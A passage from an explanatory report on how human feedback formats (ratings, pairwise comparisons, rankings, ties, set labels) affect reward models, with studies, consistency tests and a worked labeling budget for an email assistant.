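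More labels help only if judges give the answers at least some attention. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better. Xing concludes that a few careful judgments can be worth more than many careless ones.

A richer format therefore doesn't necessarily measure the intended reward better. A ranking of four contract summaries yields more information than a comparison of two, but if the judge never checks the contract, most of that information is about how the summaries read. Combining two incomparable formats always reduces ambiguity when both depend on the same reward, but if they depend on different rewards, the combined data can be impossible for any single reward to fit. A team needs evidence beyond the labels to show that one format is better.

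Response times might provide some of this evidence. Xing analyzed 31,854 trials in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds, when the bars were equally close, to 1.4 seconds, when the difference was largest. It is unclear whether this would help with contracts, since a judge who overlooks a missing clause might answer quickly and confidently.

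### Experiments that combine formats

Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, mostly robot movement and driving tasks. They used 10,000 labels of each type: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, average rewards for clusters of similar moments, and comparisons between clusters. Agents trained on the two cluster formats generally performed best, perhaps because cluster labels describe single moments, while a rating or comparison covers up to 50 steps. A cluster's average reward would be harder for people to supply than it was to simulate.

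The researchers then averaged the rewards learned from all six feedback types. The combined reward matched the best single type in one running task, but did no better than the average single type in a walking task. In early trials, every pair of types that left out corrections, the weakest type, did better than either type alone.

These results don't show whether different formats add different information. The full combination used six sets of labels, while each single type used one, so the gain could have come from more data or from averaging several models. A fairer test would compare the combination with six models trained on 60,000 comparisons. The simulation also generated all the feedback from the same true reward, directly or through agents trained on it, so it couldn't reproduce the conflicts that Hsee found in people.

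HelpSteer2-Preference has a better control. Judges rated two answers to each prompt on five-point scales, then said which was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 6,766 comparisons remained for training. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter reward model and tested how often each preferred the better answer in RewardBench's 2,985 test pairs.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
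| --- | --- |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with larger differences weighted more | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then the same ratings converted into comparisons | 92.9 |
| Weighted comparisons, then ratings | 92.2 |

Adding comparisons to ratings raised the score by 0.7 points, but converting the old ratings into comparisons didn't raise it at all. The gain therefore came from the new judgments, not from the extra training, though a second round of ratings might have helped as much as the comparisons did. The differences are also small. Chance could move a score by about half a point, and the version of each model was chosen because it scored highest on RewardBench.

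Converted ratings did worse in a separate experiment that trained a chatbot directly with DPO. The chatbot's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 32.6% with converted ratings and 40.4% with the real comparisons.

Wang and colleagues dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest spread of opinions, and another 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. Keeping the pairs with a wide spread lowered the RewardBench score by a point. But the filtering would cause problems for a developer who wants to study disagreement, because those pairs are the most likely to show that people want different things.

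### What ties and grades add

Developers often collect grades and then discard some of them. For Llama 3, judges could call an answer significantly, slightly or marginally better, or just better, but the developers trained only on the two strongest grades and treated them alike. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, instead convert each grade into a share of the population. A tie becomes 0.5, and "slightly better" becomes 0.75, meaning that 75% of people would prefer that answer. If z is this number and the gap is the first answer's predicted reward minus the second's, the penalty is:

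z × log(1 + exp(−gap)) + (1 − z) × log(1 + exp(gap))

If the labels average out to the true share, unlimited data would lead to the same reward with two grades or with five, but finer grades are less noisy. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. If judges can only name a winner, the labels are 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.16. If 40% of judges report a tie, counted as 0.5, and 60% choose A, the average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. A team would then need fewer than half as many labels for the same precision.

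To test this, an existing reward model was used to calculate the "true" share for each pair, and labels with different numbers of grades were then generated. The table shows how accurately two small models trained on these labels chose the better answer on RewardBench.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
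| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

A second experiment kept the total at 32,768 pairs and varied the proportion of ties. Making 25% of the pairs ties had little effect on Llama's accuracy and raised Gemma's by 1.7 points. It improved the predicted probabilities much more, cutting Llama's average penalty from 1.04 to 0.33. Since the number of pairs didn't change, the improvement came from the kind of label. Training can keep widening the gaps between rewards when there are no ties, but models trained only on ties learned to give every answer nearly the same reward.

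In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that adding nearly equal pairs made DPO worse at translation and summarization. Ordinary DPO still treated one answer in each of these pairs as the winner. The drop in performance disappeared when they labeled the pairs as ties and used a model that allows for them. In one such model, judges report a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold. Under this model, if equal answers tie half the time, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 48% of the time, ties 42% and loses 11%.

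Judges still need careful instructions for using the grades. If everyone agrees that A is slightly better because B has a spelling mistake, the true share of people who prefer A is 100%, but the label is 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling judges what share each grade stands for, but judges then have to predict other people's opinions. Judges can also report a tie because they missed a difference, such as a missing clause, and training on those ties teaches the model that the clause doesn't matter.

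### Four tests and the order to run them

A team can start with the comparisons it already has, then collect new labels as needed.

| Test | Result that signals a problem | Possible cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Compare three answers in all three pairs | The log odds around the loop don't add up to zero | Uneven attention, disagreement or the wrong model of noise |
| 2. Add an option to a list | The odds between the original options change | Choices depend on what else is on the list |
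| 3. Check single members of labeled sets | A set labeled good contains a bad member, or one labeled bad contains none | Overlooked failures or the wrong pooling function |
| 4. Predict one format's labels from a model fitted to another | Each model predicts its own format better | The formats measure different things |

For the contract summaries, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 0.4, 2 and −0.4, which add up to 2. With 100 judgments per pair, the sum's margin of error is about 0.8, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. As with the majority cycles described earlier, no Bradley–Terry reward can fit these judgments, because the model requires the sum to be zero. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger reward model doesn't remove this problem. The majority preferences in this example don't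 form a cycle, so judgments can fail the test without one.

A team that tests many triples will find some large sums by chance. To account for this, Xing fits a Bradley–Terry model, simulates votes from it 2,000 times and compares the real votes with the simulated ones. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log odds. Chance alone would produce an average of 2.5%, and would produce a share as high as 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

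But the misfit was small, and the evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win (p = 0.06). The votes also combined many people and prompts, so disagreement could have caused the cycles. Xing found the largest excess for coding prompts and none for mathematical ones, which is hard to explain by attention if mathematics also takes effort to check.

Passing this test doesn't rule out a bias that all the judges share. If they all add 1.5 to the value of any polished summary, the sums are still zero, but the fitted rewards include the bonus for polish.

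For the second test, one group of judges chooses between A and B, and another chooses among A, B and C. Suppose the first group splits 60% for A and 40% for B, and the second splits 45% for A, 50% for B and 5% for C. The odds of A against B have fallen from 1.5 to 0.9. With 200 judges per group, a change this large would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. C is probably acting as a decoy, though adding a near-copy of an option can also change the odds.

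The change doesn't show which group judged better. C might instead have drawn attention to the missing clauses and led more people to choose A for a good reason. A third option can also change the effect of the format. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) found in two studies that adding one altered the usual reversal between separate and joint judgments.

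Teams that use set labels should check members of both good and bad sets. If 300 randomly chosen members of good sets are all harmless, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such members are bad. This gives little reassurance when failures are much rarer than 1%, so it also helps to plant known failures in some sets and count how many the judges report. For bad sets, the team should check every member. If none is bad alone, the judge may have made a mistake or objected to how the members work together.

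The fourth test needs two models, one fitted to ratings and one to comparisons, with similar amounts of data. Each model predicts new labels in both formats, after an adjustment for any shift or scale that its own labels can't determine. Suppose each model gets 75% of new labels right in its own format and 68% in the other. The formats then appear to measure partly different things. If one model predicted both formats better, its labels would probably just be less noisy.

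To decide which format to trust, the team can ask specialists to judge a small sample without time pressure and see which model predicts their judgments better. This check is useful even when the formats agree, because judges may overlook the same missing clause in both.

### An illustration with 10,000 judgments

Suppose a team is testing an AI assistant that manages people's email and calendars. About one action in 500 is a serious failure, such as sending a private message to the wrong person. Users are also divided, since some want the assistant to ask before it sends anything and others find this annoying. The team can afford the equivalent of 10,000 pairwise comparisons. All the figures here are invented for illustration, including these costs:

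| Judgment | Cost in comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing two actions | 1 |
| Ranking four actions | 3 |
| Reporting whether anything went seriously wrong by the end of a simulated day with ten actions | 2 |
| Checking one action in the log | 1 |
| Asking a judge to repeat an earlier comparison | 1 |

To address both concerns, the team might spend 4,600 on set labels and follow-up, 2,250 on rankings, 2,100 on pairs and 1,050 on repeats.

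Set labels for 2,000 days cost 4,000. About 40 of these days contain a serious failure, and finding the action responsible costs 10 per day, or 400 in total. Another 200 pays for 100 days with planted failures, which brings the total to 4,600. Spending all of that on checking single actions would find only about nine failures. If reviewers notice 80 of the planted failures, the team should expect the labels to catch about 32 of the 40 real ones. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of the good days, following up costs another 200.

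The pairs cover seven situations, such as replying to an invitation. For each situation, 100 judges compare every pair among three possible actions, which also provides the data for the cycle test. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Half of these comparisons are repeated by the same judge to separate lasting disagreement from noise. If judges contradict themselves 20% of the time, the repeats measure that rate to within about 2.4 points overall, but only to within 11 points for any single pair.

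The rankings add a fourth action to each situation. If 250 judges each rank the actions in three situations, the team can see whether the people who want to be asked about invitations also want to be asked about other messages. The team can also use the first choices to check whether adding the fourth action changed the odds found in the pairwise comparisons, though with about 107 rankings per situation it would detect only large changes.

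A different goal would change the division:

| Main goal | Pairs | Rankings | Set labels and follow-up | Repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Address both concerns | 2,100 | 2,250 | 4,600 | 1,050 |
| Find serious failures | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Offer different versions to different groups | 2,100 | 4,800 | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| Choose one default when people mostly agree and another team handles safety | 2,100 | 7,500 | 0 | 400 |

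If we spent the whole budget on set labels and follow-up, we would find about 87 failures instead of 40, but we would learn nothing about what users prefer. Rankings are an efficient way to learn preferences because, under Plackett–Luce, ranking four similar actions gives about as much information as 3.8 comparisons and uses only as much of the budget as 3. If a ranking used as much as 4, comparisons would be more efficient, although rankings would still help to find groups of users.

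The team could spend the first 1,000 on a trial with pairs from two of the situations (600), the 100 days with planted failures (200) and 66 rankings (198). If reviewers noticed only 30% of the planted failures at a cost of 2 per day, slower reviews that caught 90% at a cost of 4 would be worth paying for, because they would find one and a half times as many failures for the same money.
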